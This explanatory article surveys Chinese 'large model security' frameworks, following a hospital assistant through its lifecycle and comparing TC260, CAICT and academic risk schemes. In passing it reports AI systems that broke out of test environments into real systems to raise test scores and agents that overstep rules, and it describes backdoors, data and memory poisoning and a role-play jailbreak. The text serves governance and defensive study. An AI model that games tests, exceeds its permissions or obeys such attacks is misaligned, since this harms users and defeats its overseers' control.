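# What Large Model Security Covers, from Training to Application, and Why Its Areas Overlap

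## What do "large model", "security" and "lifecycle" mean?

Large model security (in Chinese 大模型安全, *da moxing anquan*) is the protection of a large language model, the products that use it and the machines that run it against accidental harm, attack and misuse, from the collection of its training data until the model is retired. The phrase is most common in China, where writers usually divide the work into five areas, though published frameworks divide it differently. Data security covers the data the model learns from and handles. Model security covers the trained network and its behaviour, and application security covers the product built around it. System security covers the underlying hardware, software and suppliers. Content security covers whether the model's inputs and outputs are lawful and harmless.

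### Large models and their weights

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict and produce language. A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units. Each connection between two units has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit influences the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake, so that it does a little better next time. The model's knowledge comes from this training rather than from programmers writing it in by hand. It is stored in the weights, but researchers do not know in what form, so an engineer who finds a wrong drug dose in an answer has no entry to look up and correct.

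Many writers use "parameters" and "weights" for the same thing. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion of them. A glossary in Xinmin Evening News' *让人工智能“轻装上阵”* (2025) compares them to 671 billion neurons in a human brain, though connections between neurons would be a closer comparison. At one byte per weight, they take up about 671 gigabytes, which fits on a single large disk, and anyone who copies those files has the model.

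Chen and Dong (2025), in *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设*, an article on competition law, define a "large model" as a machine-learning model with billions or even trillions of parameters. The Chinese term therefore also covers models that work with images or sound. Much of the security literature still focuses on language models. For example, Wang and colleagues (2024), of the Chinese developer Zhipu, refer in *多视角看大模型安全及实践* to large models, "especially large language models".

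An LLM handles text as tokens, each about the length of a word or part of one. It calculates how probable each possible next token is given the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because the pick usually involves some chance, the same question can get different answers, which makes an LLM harder to test than ordinary software.

### A hospital assistant from first data to retirement

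Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that answers questions from doctors and nurses, finds the right passage in a patient's record or the hospital's guidelines, and books follow-up appointments. The hospital will not train an LLM from scratch, since building a leading system that way costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Instead, it buys the assistant from a medical software firm (the vendor), which has adapted a model from a large AI company (the developer). Such arrangements are common.

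Work begins with *data preparation*, which produces the training dataset years before the hospital hears of the product. The developer gathers web pages, books and licensed collections, removes duplicates and unwanted material, and pays annotators to write or grade example answers. Training sets for models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 run to more than ten trillion tokens, according to *亦正亦邪大模型* (2024), the introduction to a special issue of a Chinese computing journal. That is too much for people to read, so *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Chinese national standard for generative AI services offered to the public, relies on sampling as well as automatic filters. A provider must check a random sample from each source before collecting from it and another afterwards, and must reject the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The same person may not both annotate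 and review data for a task.

In *pretraining*, the developer's researchers run that dataset through the network on thousands of specialised chips. The network predicts the next token, and the training algorithm compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the weights. This repeats across the whole dataset. The result is a base model, a set of weights that can continue almost any text plausibly but makes a poor assistant. If someone asks a base model what dose of a drug to give, it may continue with three more exam questions instead of answering, because exam questions often come in lists.

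*Post-training* turns the base model into one that follows instructions and refuses some requests. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from task instructions, from alignment tuning, which pushes its answers towards human values such as honesty. A well-known method for alignment tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a scoring model that predicts their preferences, and a training algorithm adjusts the LLM so that its answers score well. The developer now has a chat model. The vendor fine-tunes it, which means continuing the training on a much smaller set of medical questions and old discharge letters, to get a medical version with somewhat different weights.

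Both companies test their models. According to Huang and colleagues, a model that fails goes back to one of the training steps. Some of the testing is red teaming, in which dedicated testers look for weaknesses in the model and ways to misuse it.

The next stage, *packaging*, is mostly engineering. The vendor's staff bundle the weights with the program that cuts text into tokens, the configuration files and the code needed to run everything, so that a customer can install the model. They often store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper machines. The developer did something similar when it released its chat model for anyone to download, which is how the vendor got it. That release made the chat model an open-weight model, as the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the term.

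During *deployment*, the hospital's IT staff install the package on the hospital's servers, decide which accounts can access it, set up filters on incoming and outgoing text (often called guardrails), and turn on logging. A hospital without suitable machines would rent them, and a cloud provider would then do part of this work. The result is a running service. Each time somebody sends it text, the model uses its weights to compute a reply, which is called inference. Inference doesn't change the weights, so the model does not learn from the conversation, although the logs may well keep it.

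At the *application* stage, the vendor's programmers and the hospital's staff build the assistant around the running service, which still has no information about this hospital. They write a prompt with standing instructions, such as to answer briefly and name the guideline used. They add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step that fetches relevant pages from patient records and guidelines when someone asks a question and adds them to the model's input. They also connect the appointment system as a tool that the model can operate, which makes the assistant an agent. The World Internet Conference describes an agent as a system that needs little help from people to plan a task with several steps, work through it, operate tools and respond to its surroundings. The standing instructions, the nurse's question and the fetched page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Doctors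 and nurses then use the assistant, which answers questions, writes summaries and books appointments for patients.

*Maintenance* lasts as long as the assistant does. The vendor releases software patches and new versions of the weights, hospital staff replace outdated guidelines, and the IT department reads the logs. The State Administration for Market Regulation and its partner agency suggest that providers retest a model after any optimisation, update or upgrade, as one way to keep its output safe. Providers must regularly audit the code they use and inspect the model for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. This stage produces new versions and, if people are careful, a record of what went wrong.

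At *retirement*, the IT department shuts the service down, removes its access to the appointment system, and decides which logs, search indexes and copies of the weights to delete and which to keep because the law requires it. This leaves an archive and, ideally, proof of deletion. The hospital can retire only its own assistant. Nobody can recall open weights once they are released, so anyone who has downloaded the developer's chat model can keep running it.

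These stages do not form a strict sequence. Conversations from the wards could become training data for the next version, in which case the Chinese standard calls for records showing that users agreed. Papers also divide the lifecycle differently. *On large language models safety, security, and privacy* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides it into pretraining, fine-tuning and inference, while *亦正亦邪大模型* has four stages, with data preparation first and alignment with human values in the middle. Neither has a separate stage for packaging, maintenance or retirement.

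### One Chinese word, two English ones

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It is the second half of the words for national security (国家安全) and cybersecurity (网络安全), as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out. Chinese speakers also use it for "AI safety" in the sense of the international AI safety summits. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, adds that the word can cover extreme risks, the cybersecurity of models, and the control of politically sensitive content. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context does not make the meaning clear.

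"Large model security" and "large model safety" are therefore often translations of the same phrase, 大模型安全. The article by Wang and colleagues has this phrase in its Chinese title, but uses "Large Model Safety" in its English title and "large model security" in its English abstract. The choice also varies between authors. *Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) surveys "Large Model and Agent Safety", whereas *基于业务场景的大模型安全风险评估体系研究* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of risk assessment, uses "large model security" in its English title.

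Official texts vary as well. The 2025 national standard's own English title uses "security". Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, changed this to "safety" in most places because they judged that the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with sabotage or deliberate abuse. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the official English version of a major Communist Party decision of July 2024 also used AI "safety" where translations of some earlier documents had "security". So the English word in a title is weak evidence of what the work covers.

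### Safety, security and privacy in their narrow senses

Some researchers want to keep "safety" and "security" separate, while others doubt that the distinction holds. Zhang and colleagues offer clear, narrow definitions. They define safety as a model's ability to function correctly and consistently, without unintended behaviour, when there is no outside threat. Their examples of safety failures include hallucination, in which a model produces fluent but false statements. If the hospital assistant invents a dose for a child with asthma, and nobody has tampered with anything, that is a safety failure.

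Security is the model's resilience against adversaries who try to manipulate it. Suppose somebody slipped altered examples into the vendor's fine-tuning data, so that the assistant recommends one company's drug whenever a certain phrase appears in the question. The hospital's assistant then has a backdoor, which is a security failure. The harm to the patient might be the same as from the invented dose, but in this case somebody intended it.

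Privacy means protecting sensitive information from unauthorised access, use or disclosure. If an assistant repeats a former patient's diagnosis word for word from one of the old discharge letters in its fine-tuning data, it has leaked private information, even if no one was trying to extract it. Zhang and colleagues use the term more broadly than in everyday usage, to cover the model's parameters as well as training data and users' personal details.

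Surprisingly, they place jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own restrictions) under safety, although a jailbreak normally involves someone trying to get around the rules.

Computer security has an older vocabulary that classifies failures by the property lost. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something. The hospital loses it when an outsider reads patient records through the assistant or copies the vendor's weights. Integrity means that data and systems stay free of unauthorised or accidental changes. If somebody quietly edits a guideline, the hospital loses integrity even if no confidential information leaks. Availability means that the system works when people need it. The hospital loses it when a flood of requests makes the assistant unreachable during a night shift, or when a water pipe bursts in the server room.

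As the burst pipe suggests, these three properties do not depend on anyone's intentions. Some LLM faults do not clearly fall under any of them. For example, when the assistant invents a dose, no outsider has read anything, the files are intact and the service is running. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the Chinese government think tank CAICT, also distinguishes AI security from traditional network and data security, on the grounds that risks arise in more varied places, testing is harder and defences are still exploratory.

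### Protecting models and using models for protection

Using AI for security is a neighbouring field with almost the same name in Chinese. In *人工智能安全*, a set of course slides from Zhejiang University, Ji calls AI security a double-edged sword because AI helps to solve security problems, such as detecting fraudulent phone calls, but also creates new ones, as when small changes to a stop sign lead a self-driving car to drive on. Large model security deals with the problems AI creates. Using LLMs to find intruders, analyse malicious software or write decoy data for attackers to steal belongs to the neighbouring field, and the special issue introduced by *亦正亦邪大模型* puts such uses in a separate category. China's Cybersecurity Law makes a similar division. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #23*, the law's new Article 20 commits the state to improving safety and security oversight of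 AI and, separately, to using AI to improve cybersecurity management.

大模型安全 means the security of large models, while many Chinese vendors use the reverse order, 安全大模型, for an LLM that does cybersecurity work. *AI重塑网络安全* (2026), a market survey by 数说安全, calls agents that do this work 安全智能体, "security agents". But 安全大模型 can equally mean "a safe large model", as it does in *亦正亦邪大模型*, so word order helps only a little. If the hospital bought an LLM to watch its network for intruders, that LLM would be a cybersecurity tool. It would also have its own weights, training data and permissions, and would need the same protection as the assistant on the wards.

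## What does the full-lifecycle definition include, and how do frameworks divide it?

The broad definition of large model security covers the whole lifecycle and lists five areas to protect. Chinese official texts mostly agree on that timespan, but they divide the subject differently and sometimes use the same term for different sets of faults.

### Where the definition comes from

The list of five areas is a common composite with no single author. Its parts appear separately, under roughly the same headings, in Chinese policy and industry documents. In its January 2026 report, the think tank CAICT describes voluntary safety commitments, signed by 22 companies, with headings for data security, model security and infrastructure security (close to what others call system security). A Chinese industry alliance includes content security in its safety benchmark. CAICT itself divides the work into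 three "sides," one of which is application.

CAICT's 2026 report builds on four earlier ones, the oldest a 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI. Its *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) organised the work by management step, from setting up governance to identifying, assessing and responding to risks. That order suits a risk manager but gives an engineer little idea where to look. The 2026 report instead organises the work by stage, in a scheme of "two horizontals and three verticals" (两横三纵). The verticals are development, deployment and application, and the horizontals are management and technology, which apply to all three.

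For the hospital's assistant, the development side would include red teaming, the deployment side would include scanning the software packages for flaws, and the application side would include deciding which staff may ask about which patients.

CAICT's researchers give two main reasons for covering the whole lifecycle instead of fixing one vulnerability at a time. First, people operate LLMs in ordinary language, which gives attackers many more ways in. Second, nobody can fully inspect training on huge datasets, so a threat introduced there can stay hidden. The researchers compare traditional network defence to a single wall and AI defence to a jigsaw, because defenders must now guard the data, the model and the development process separately.

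The scheme covers the end of the lifecycle only lightly, since retirement has no side of its own. Some companies go further. China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms operator that CAICT cites as an example, checks its AI applications for data leaks and misused permissions at every stage up to taking them offline.

### Three versions of a national framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, sets out the risks in more detail. TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024 to promote coordination among governments, companies and researchers, according to the English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). That version had two classes of risk. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) describes the first as risks that belong to AI by its very nature, and the second as possible misuse or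 abuse of the technology. Version 1.0 already covered design, training, testing, deployment and maintenance, according to a consultancy's summary, Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework*.

Version 2.0 followed in 2025 and added a third class, derivative risks, for effects on society as a whole, such as disruption of employment (China Daily). It also contained technical recommendations for each stage of the lifecycle, according to SESEC. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that it covered in more depth both catastrophic risks and open-source models, which Chinese developers were releasing quickly.

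TC260 had already considered in version 1.0 that AI might become autonomous and try to seize control from people, but that version had only two classes of risk. Version 3.0 puts the loss of human control in the third class, as a derivative risk.

TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's annual Cybersecurity Week, as reported in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It had drafted the text with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law, said the main change is closer attention to agents, because large models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. Wen added that the framework is not mandatory, though regulators may use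 it as a benchmark.

In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the three classes correspond to three ways of looking at AI. Seen as information technology, AI consists of models, algorithms, data and computing facilities, which inevitably have defects or weak points. These are the inherent risks. Seen as a tool, AI is something that people can misuse, by mistake or on purpose, which gives the application risks. Seen as a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, AI affects social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, and might even escape human control. These are the derivative risks. (The framework's English contents page has "secondary" for this class in one chapter and "derivative" in another.)

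TC260 sorts the inherent risks into four groups:

- Model risks include hallucination, weak safety training, injection attacks, and behaviour that departs from what the developer expected.
- Algorithm risks are decisions that nobody can explain, bias, and poor robustness, which means that performance drops when conditions change or somebody interferes.
- Data risks have the longest list, with seven entries. They range from training text of unknown origin and careless annotation to poisoning and poor synthetic data.
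- Risks in computing facilities and the running environment concern chips, computing networks, software components and the supply chain.

TC260's list of application risks starts with agents, which may have excessive permissions, misread what the user wants, call tools that an attacker controls or rely on corrupted memory. It then covers robots and other AI with a physical body, whose hallucinations can injure people, and effects on cybersecurity, including attacks that an unskilled person can launch by giving instructions in ordinary language.

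The framework's classes overlap, as its treatment of autonomous behaviour shows. TC260's inherent risks include models that broke out of a test environment and intruded into real outside systems to get a better test score. Its application risks include agents that overstep the rules while pursuing a legitimate task and attack information systems on their own initiative. Escape from human control appears again as a derivative risk. A single break-out could therefore fit any of the three classes, depending on whether the person classifying it starts from the model, the agent or the wider consequences.

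### One kind of tampering, several headings

Tampering is spread even more widely. Somebody who wants a model to misbehave can alter its training data, its weights, the documents it consults, its memory or the machines it runs on. TC260 covers all of these, in at least six entries:

- Under model risks, attackers may change the weights directly or plant a backdoor. This is part of the entry on injection attacks, next to malicious instructions in the model's input.
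- Under data risks, the entry on poisoning covers altered training data that corrupts the weights. It also covers changes made when the model is already in service, to knowledge bases, document collections, web pages and the memory of agents.
- Under computing risks, a flaw or backdoor in chips or in the platform that schedules the work may let someone alter the model, steal the weights or take over a training run.
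- A further entry concerns backdoors in software components, from development frameworks to the plugins that agents use.
- Under agent risks, one entry covers poisoned tools and false data in a tool's replies.
- Another entry under agent risks covers contaminated memory.

Altered weights come up in three places and an agent's memory in two. Suppose the hospital's assistant keeps notes between conversations, and someone adds a false note that a patient has no allergies. This counts as both data poisoning in the inherent class and memory contamination in the application class.

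Problems repeat across the list because TC260 names some groups after a component (data, model, computing facilities), others after a kind of product (agents, robots), and one after what suffers the damage (cybersecurity), and a single incident can involve all three. This repetition is not necessarily a mistake, since a reader using the list as a checklist can start from any of these headings and find the problem. However, adding up the entries would count some faults two or three times.

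The repetition also matters to the people who carry out the checks. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, on two weak spots in current compliance work. One is routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, and weak guardrails. The other is coordination, because AI produces complicated risks where fields such as data security and personal information protection overlap.

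### Dividing by stage and by trigger

Two large research papers divide the field more systematically. Wang, Zhang and colleagues divide it by lifecycle stage, and Jia and colleagues by what triggers the harm.

*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) reviews more than 900 papers and arranges them by stage of a model's life, from data preparation through pretraining and post-training to deployment and use. In the title, "full stack" means covering this whole process. The survey has a separate chapter on editing and unlearning, two ways to change or remove something a model has learned without retraining it from scratch. Within deployment, it separates plain models from agents with tools and memory.

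Their comparison with 25 earlier surveys shows that those surveys covered security problems in finished models much more than problems that arise before a model exists. Nineteen dealt with deployment, while only seven dealt with data preparation and six with pretraining. None covered all six topics in the comparison, which also included fine-tuning, editing and evaluation. Several were general surveys of LLMs, so the figures do not show neglect by security researchers alone.

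The survey's coverage is slightly narrower than the term "full stack" suggests. In computing, the stack normally includes hardware, but the survey has no chapter on chips or cloud systems. It also has no chapter on retirement, so its scope is closer to the full life of the weights than that of a product.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, started from cases instead. They collected material from 219 core publications, incident databases and technical reports. Six LLMs recorded each case on a standard card, with fields for the trigger, the people affected and the likely causes, and human experts checked the result where the models disagreed. In a trial on 100 cases, this method raised agreement between labellers (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement) from 0.74 for humans alone to 0.89. The final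 set had 523 cases from 2021 to 2024.

The researchers grouped the cases into 28 types, and the types into two classes. Inherent risks (255 cases) arise without malicious outside interference and comprise hallucination, bias, overstepped abilities and leaks of sensitive information. Application risks (268 cases) arise when an outsider deliberately triggers them, for example by poisoning training data, manipulating prompts or extracting the model.

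The English abstract calls these classes "internal safety" and "application security". The wording fits because the classes divide almost exactly as safety and security do in their narrow senses. However, the researchers do not draw the line quite consistently. In their theory, application risk includes honest misuse and changes in the environment, but when they sort the cases, they require a clear intention to attack. If a tired nurse types the wrong patient's name into the assistant, the error is an application risk under the first definition but has no obvious place under the second.

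Jia and colleagues report that their categories have clear boundaries and little overlap. Three independent experts applied the scheme to seven real cases, classified more than 87 percent of them correctly, and rated the clarity of the boundaries 3.9 out of 5. Seven cases are not many for 28 types. The card also has a single field for the class, which forces a choice between inherent and application risk, so some of the apparent separation comes from the form. Their sample card describes a jailbreak in which users told ChatGPT to play a character without restrictions, and labels it an application risk. But the causes it lists come from training (too few adversarial examples), the model (safety checks with low priority during text generation), and the product around it (weak checking of user input).

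### The same term with different contents

TC260 and Jia and colleagues both use the Chinese terms for inherent risk (内生安全风险) and application risk (应用安全风险), but they classify some risks differently. TC260 treats data poisoning as an inherent risk because the weakness is in the data, while Jia and colleagues treat it as an application risk because somebody outside has to do the poisoning. They differ in the same way on changes to the weights and malicious instructions in the input. When an agent misunderstands its task because it plans badly, with no attacker involved, TC260 counts this as an application risk, but it would be inherent by the definition of Jia and colleagues.

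CAICT uses "derivative" in a third way. One problem it classes as derivative involves Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines. When people used Ollama to install DeepSeek privately, it opened a network port by default and required no password, so a stranger could reach the service and feed it false information or shut it down. TC260 would count a badly configured component like this as an inherent risk and keeps "derivative" for effects on society. CAICT also discusses discriminatory hiring software under derivative problems, whereas TC260 lists algorithmic bias as inherent.

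Each of these choices follows from a reasonable principle. But a statement such as "most of our risks are inherent" means little unless the speaker names the framework. Two companies could report the same incidents under the same Chinese headings and get very different totals for each heading.

The table below also includes AILuminate, a test of generative AI systems from the industry consortium MLCommons. According to CAICT, it covers 12 categories of hazard, grouped into physical, non-physical and contextual harm. It belongs to a tradition that starts from the damage, with little attention to the cause. Jia and colleagues see a deeper split in the field between researchers who trace causes and write mostly for engineers, and those who study consequences and write mostly for policymakers. They see few links between the two groups.

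| Scheme | Dividing principle | Stages covered | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five areas (composite) | What needs protection | All, from data collection to retirement | Wider effects on society, such as lost jobs |
| TC260, version 3.0 | Whether the risk lies in the technology, its use or its effects on society | All, from design to withdrawal | Binding duties |
| CAICT, 2026 | Stage, crossed with management and technology | Development, deployment, application | Retirement as a separate stage |
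| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Stage in the life of the weights | Data preparation, pretraining, post-training, deployment, use | Chips and cloud systems; retirement |
| Jia and colleagues | Whether an outsider deliberately set off the harm | Data preparation, training, deployment, maintenance | Faulty hardware; grading of catastrophic risks |
| AILuminate | Kind of harm | The finished system | Where the fault began |

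A scheme is most useful to people whose work matches how it divides the field. An engineer preparing a dataset can go straight to the relevant chapter of the survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. An investigator who does not yet know whether anyone attacked the hospital's assistant will struggle with the scheme of Jia and colleagues, because using it requires knowing that first. Someone testing a finished chatbot from outside can use a list of harms without knowing how the developer trained the model.

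### The case for covering every stage

The simplest argument for the wide definition is that the organizations using a model cannot repair faults introduced during its development. A company that builds on an open or purchased model usually knows little about its data, software and parameters. According to CAICT, such a company can only add a knowledge base or guardrails afterwards, and these do not effectively prevent inherent risks. The hospital is one step further removed, because it depends on the vendor, which depends on the developer. If security began at deployment, nobody at the hospital could do much about a fault in the pretraining data.

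Concentrating on the model would be the opposite mistake. In the Ollama case, a stranger could have used the open port even if DeepSeek's developers had trained the model perfectly. Testing the model before release would not have found the problem, because the problem arose only when somebody installed the software.

The cases collected by Jia and colleagues support the same conclusion. Of the 523 cases, 268 involved attackers and 255 were the model's own errors, so a security team that looked for only one kind would have missed about half. These figures don't measure real-world frequencies, because the cases come partly from research papers, researchers write about attacks that interest them, and many ordinary errors never reach a database. The near-even split suggests that both kinds are common enough to matter, but it is weaker evidence that they are equally common.

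Experts in CNR's report on version 3.0 go further, saying that a small mistake at any stage, from collecting data to serving the public, may be magnified as it spreads, though they offer no measurements. This is plausible for early mistakes, because one base model can end up in thousands of products, but less obvious for late ones. If the hospital gives an account too many permissions, the damage could be serious, but it will probably stay within the hospital.

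Dividing security by stage is also practical, because new attacks appear constantly while the stages change slowly. TC260 has had to revise its list of risks twice in three years, and much of the newest material concerns agents and robots. But every model will still need data, training and machines to run on. A company that organises its checks by stage can add a new attack to an existing list without redrawing its whole plan.

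### Can such a wide definition guide anyone?

A definition that covers everything can be criticized for giving no one useful guidance, and the entries in version 3.0 lend that objection some support. TC260's entry on supply-chain risk describes countries that use export controls to cut off chips and software, and its entry on robots includes emotional dependence on a machine companion. A hospital's IT department can do nothing about the first and very little about the second, yet the document covers both alongside poisoned data and open ports.

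People who favour the wide view also make this complaint. CAICT's researchers write that model developers find it hard to turn abstract principles into practical requirements. Users of AI have similar trouble with impact assessments, because nobody can calculate how likely a system is to replace workers or help someone make a biological weapon. In large companies, the AI security team often belongs to one business department, while the work involves IT, research and legal staff in many others. Jia and colleagues call the general problem a gap between theory and operation, in which regulators have settled the broad principles but organisations lack standard tools for applying them.

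The full-lifecycle definition sets the outer boundary so that nobody forgets a stage. Priorities then come from grading the risks. In version 3.0, TC260 recommends grading them by the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use, and then matching the response to the grade. A separate chapter has guidelines for developing models, building and deploying applications, running them, and using them. A reader responsible for only one of these activities can start there and skip most of the document.

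Jia and colleagues go furthest in turning this reply into a procedure. They adapt DREAD, a method for rating threats to software, in which assessors score a risk from 1 to 9 on five points: damage (Da), reproducibility (R), exploitability (E), affected users (A) and discoverability (Di). Two formulas combine the scores:

Impact = 0.6 × Da + 0.4 × A

Likelihood = 0.4 × R + 0.4 × E + 0.2 × Di

Each result then falls into one of three bands, with boundaries at 3 and 7, and a table combines the bands of the two results into a high, medium or low grade. Their worked example is close to the hospital's concerns. Researchers had asked a chatbot built into a search engine about 50 commonly prescribed drugs. Only 54 percent of its 500 answers agreed with the scientific consensus, and experts judged that 22 percent could lead to serious harm or death. Jia and colleagues gave this case 9 for damage and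 9 for affected users, so the impact is 9. They gave it 7 for reproducibility, 8 for exploitability and 6 for discoverability, which makes the likelihood 2.8 + 3.2 + 1.2 = 7.2. Both results are in the top band, so the grade is high.

They use the grade to give concrete advice, which a hospital could follow without reading about export controls. In medicine and law, the provider must check the model's answers against authoritative sources as the model produces them. For news and general information, the provider should show where an answer came from and how confident the system is. For creative writing, such checks are optional.

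One weakness of the method is that DREAD was designed for attacks, so "exploitability" is an awkward fit when a patient simply asks a question and gets a bad answer. Another is discoverability. Risks that show up in ordinary use score high and well-hidden ones score low, so hiding a backdoor better makes it look less likely, though going from the highest discoverability score to the lowest takes only 1.6 points off the likelihood. The scores also depend on the assessors' judgement, and a different panel might not give the same numbers.

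Jia and colleagues also leave catastrophic risks out of their three grades, because these combine very low probability with extreme impact and long, uncertain chains of causes. They want specialists to assess them separately. So the reply to the objection is good for hallucinated doses, poisoned documents and stolen weights, but much weaker for the loss of human control, the risk that stretches the wide definition furthest.

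Limited evidence suggests that companies can work with a broad scheme. By July 2025, 18 companies had published what they were doing under the voluntary commitments, and CAICT counts 43 disclosed practices, such as red-teaming methods and emergency plans. These self-reported practices show that broad headings can lead to specific tasks, but they do not measure whether the companies' models now fail less often.

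## What does each area protect, and why can one fault belong to several?

Four of the five areas of large model security are named after parts of the system: the data, the model, the application, and the underlying machines and software. The fifth, content security, is named after what the system accepts and produces, whichever part is responsible. This difference in naming explains much of the overlap between the areas, but some overlap would remain under any set of labels.

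### Data, model, application and system

Data security protects the origin, integrity and confidentiality of everything a model learns from or handles. For the hospital's assistant, this includes the developer's web pages, the vendor's discharge letters, the records and guidelines that staff search, and the logs. Typical faults are poisoned data and training text that still contains personal information, which the model may later repeat. Both often begin in data preparation or fine-tuning, but a poisoned guideline can arrive years later, when the assistant is in use. Huawei Cloud's *How Do I Evaluate and Protect the Safety of Pangu Models?* (2025), a help page for customers, extends data protection to deletion.

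Most tests of data are checks of paperwork and samples. Assessors ask where each collection came from and whether the people in it consented. China has a national standard devoted to training data, the State Administration for Market Regulation's (SAMR) *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025). It covers pretraining data from collection through preprocessing to use, and has a separate chapter on fine-tuning data. Developers can also plant "canaries" in the data, made-up strings such as a fake patient number, and see whether the trained model repeats them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, include canaries among their defences for the data stage.

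Random sampling can reveal common faults but usually misses rare ones. If one item in a million carries a planted trigger, a sample of 4,000 has about a 0.4 percent chance of containing at least one.

Model security protects the weights and the behaviour they produce. One typical fault is theft, in which someone copies the files, or sends the model many questions and trains a second model on the answers. Another fault is the loss of refusals during fine-tuning, which can happen without anyone intending it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang explain that even harmless fine-tuning for a specialist field can weaken a model's safety training, because the process rewards completing tasks but not staying safe. If the vendor's medical version answers dangerous questions that the developer's chat model refused, this may be the reason. Refusals weaken in post-training, while theft is mostly a danger from packaging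 onwards, once the weights exist as files.

To catch lost refusals, testers ask the model the same questions before and after every change and compare the answers. To look for a backdoor, they also try phrases that might trigger it. A backdoor is much harder to find when it responds to meaning, such as any question about a certain rare disease, because there is no fixed phrase to search for. Huawei Cloud takes a narrower view of model security and describes only protection against theft, by keeping the model's structure and weights scrambled while it runs.

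Application security protects the product around the model, including its prompts, permissions and connected tools. A typical fault is an account with more permissions than the job needs. Another is a program that passes the model's output to a second program without checking it, so a badly formed reply can cause a wrong booking. Programmers introduce both faults while building the product, and may do so again when they connect a new tool during maintenance. Tests need realistic documents, tools and permissions, and they should count unauthorised actions as well as bad wording. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a jailbreak that produces unsafe text is not equivalent to an agent sending an unauthorised email. The model's reply may also look harmless while the model changes a database query.

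System security protects the hardware, software, networks and suppliers that everything else depends on. Typical faults are a flawed software package and a service that strangers can reach over the network, as in the Ollama case. These faults arise mostly during packaging, deployment and maintenance, but a developer's training machines need the same care.

Much of this area is ordinary computer security. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 security advisories (public notices of software flaws) that mentioned LLM components. The most common weakness, in 24 advisories, let an outsider's input run as program code. Two others appeared in 22 advisories each. One let input run as a system command, and the other loaded stored data in an unsafe way that could run code hidden in it. They found no new kind of programming mistake specific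 to LLMs. The hospital's IT department can therefore test this area largely with methods it already knows, such as scanning packages for published flaws, auditing code and checking which ports are open.

### Content security in a national standard

Content security aims to keep input and output lawful and harmless. Typical faults are answers that insult an ethnic group or reveal someone's private details. These faults become visible when people use the application, but they may originate as early as data preparation.

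China's rules on this are in SAMR's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (GB/T 45654-2025), the standard that sets the 5 percent limit for data sources. It has chapters on training data, models and safety measures but none on content, although all three include rules about content. The standard applies to services for the public, so it probably wouldn't cover an assistant for hospital staff but could cover a version for patients.

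The full English translation, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), has an appendix listing 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, promotion of terrorism or obscenity, and false and harmful information.
- Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health.
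- Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets.
- Seven are violations of other people's rights, including their health, reputation, privacy and personal information.
- Two apply to services with higher safety needs, such as medical information. These are grossly inaccurate content, and content that contains no gross error but cannot help the user.

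To test answers, a provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it at least once a month. It also needs a bank of at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and another of at least 500 legitimate questions the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, gender and health. The legitimate questions stop a provider from passing the test by having its model refuse everything sensitive.

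| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10 percent of each type | 98 percent acceptable |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90 percent free of all 31 risks |
| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90 percent free of all 31 risks |
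| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5 percent refused |

The 90 percent requirement is in the standard's main text, while the other pass rates in the table come from an appendix of reference methods. The questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so the lower pass rate for answers does not mean that the standard is more relaxed about them. A service can still pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000, and with a sample of that size, chance alone can move the result by about two percentage points in either direction.

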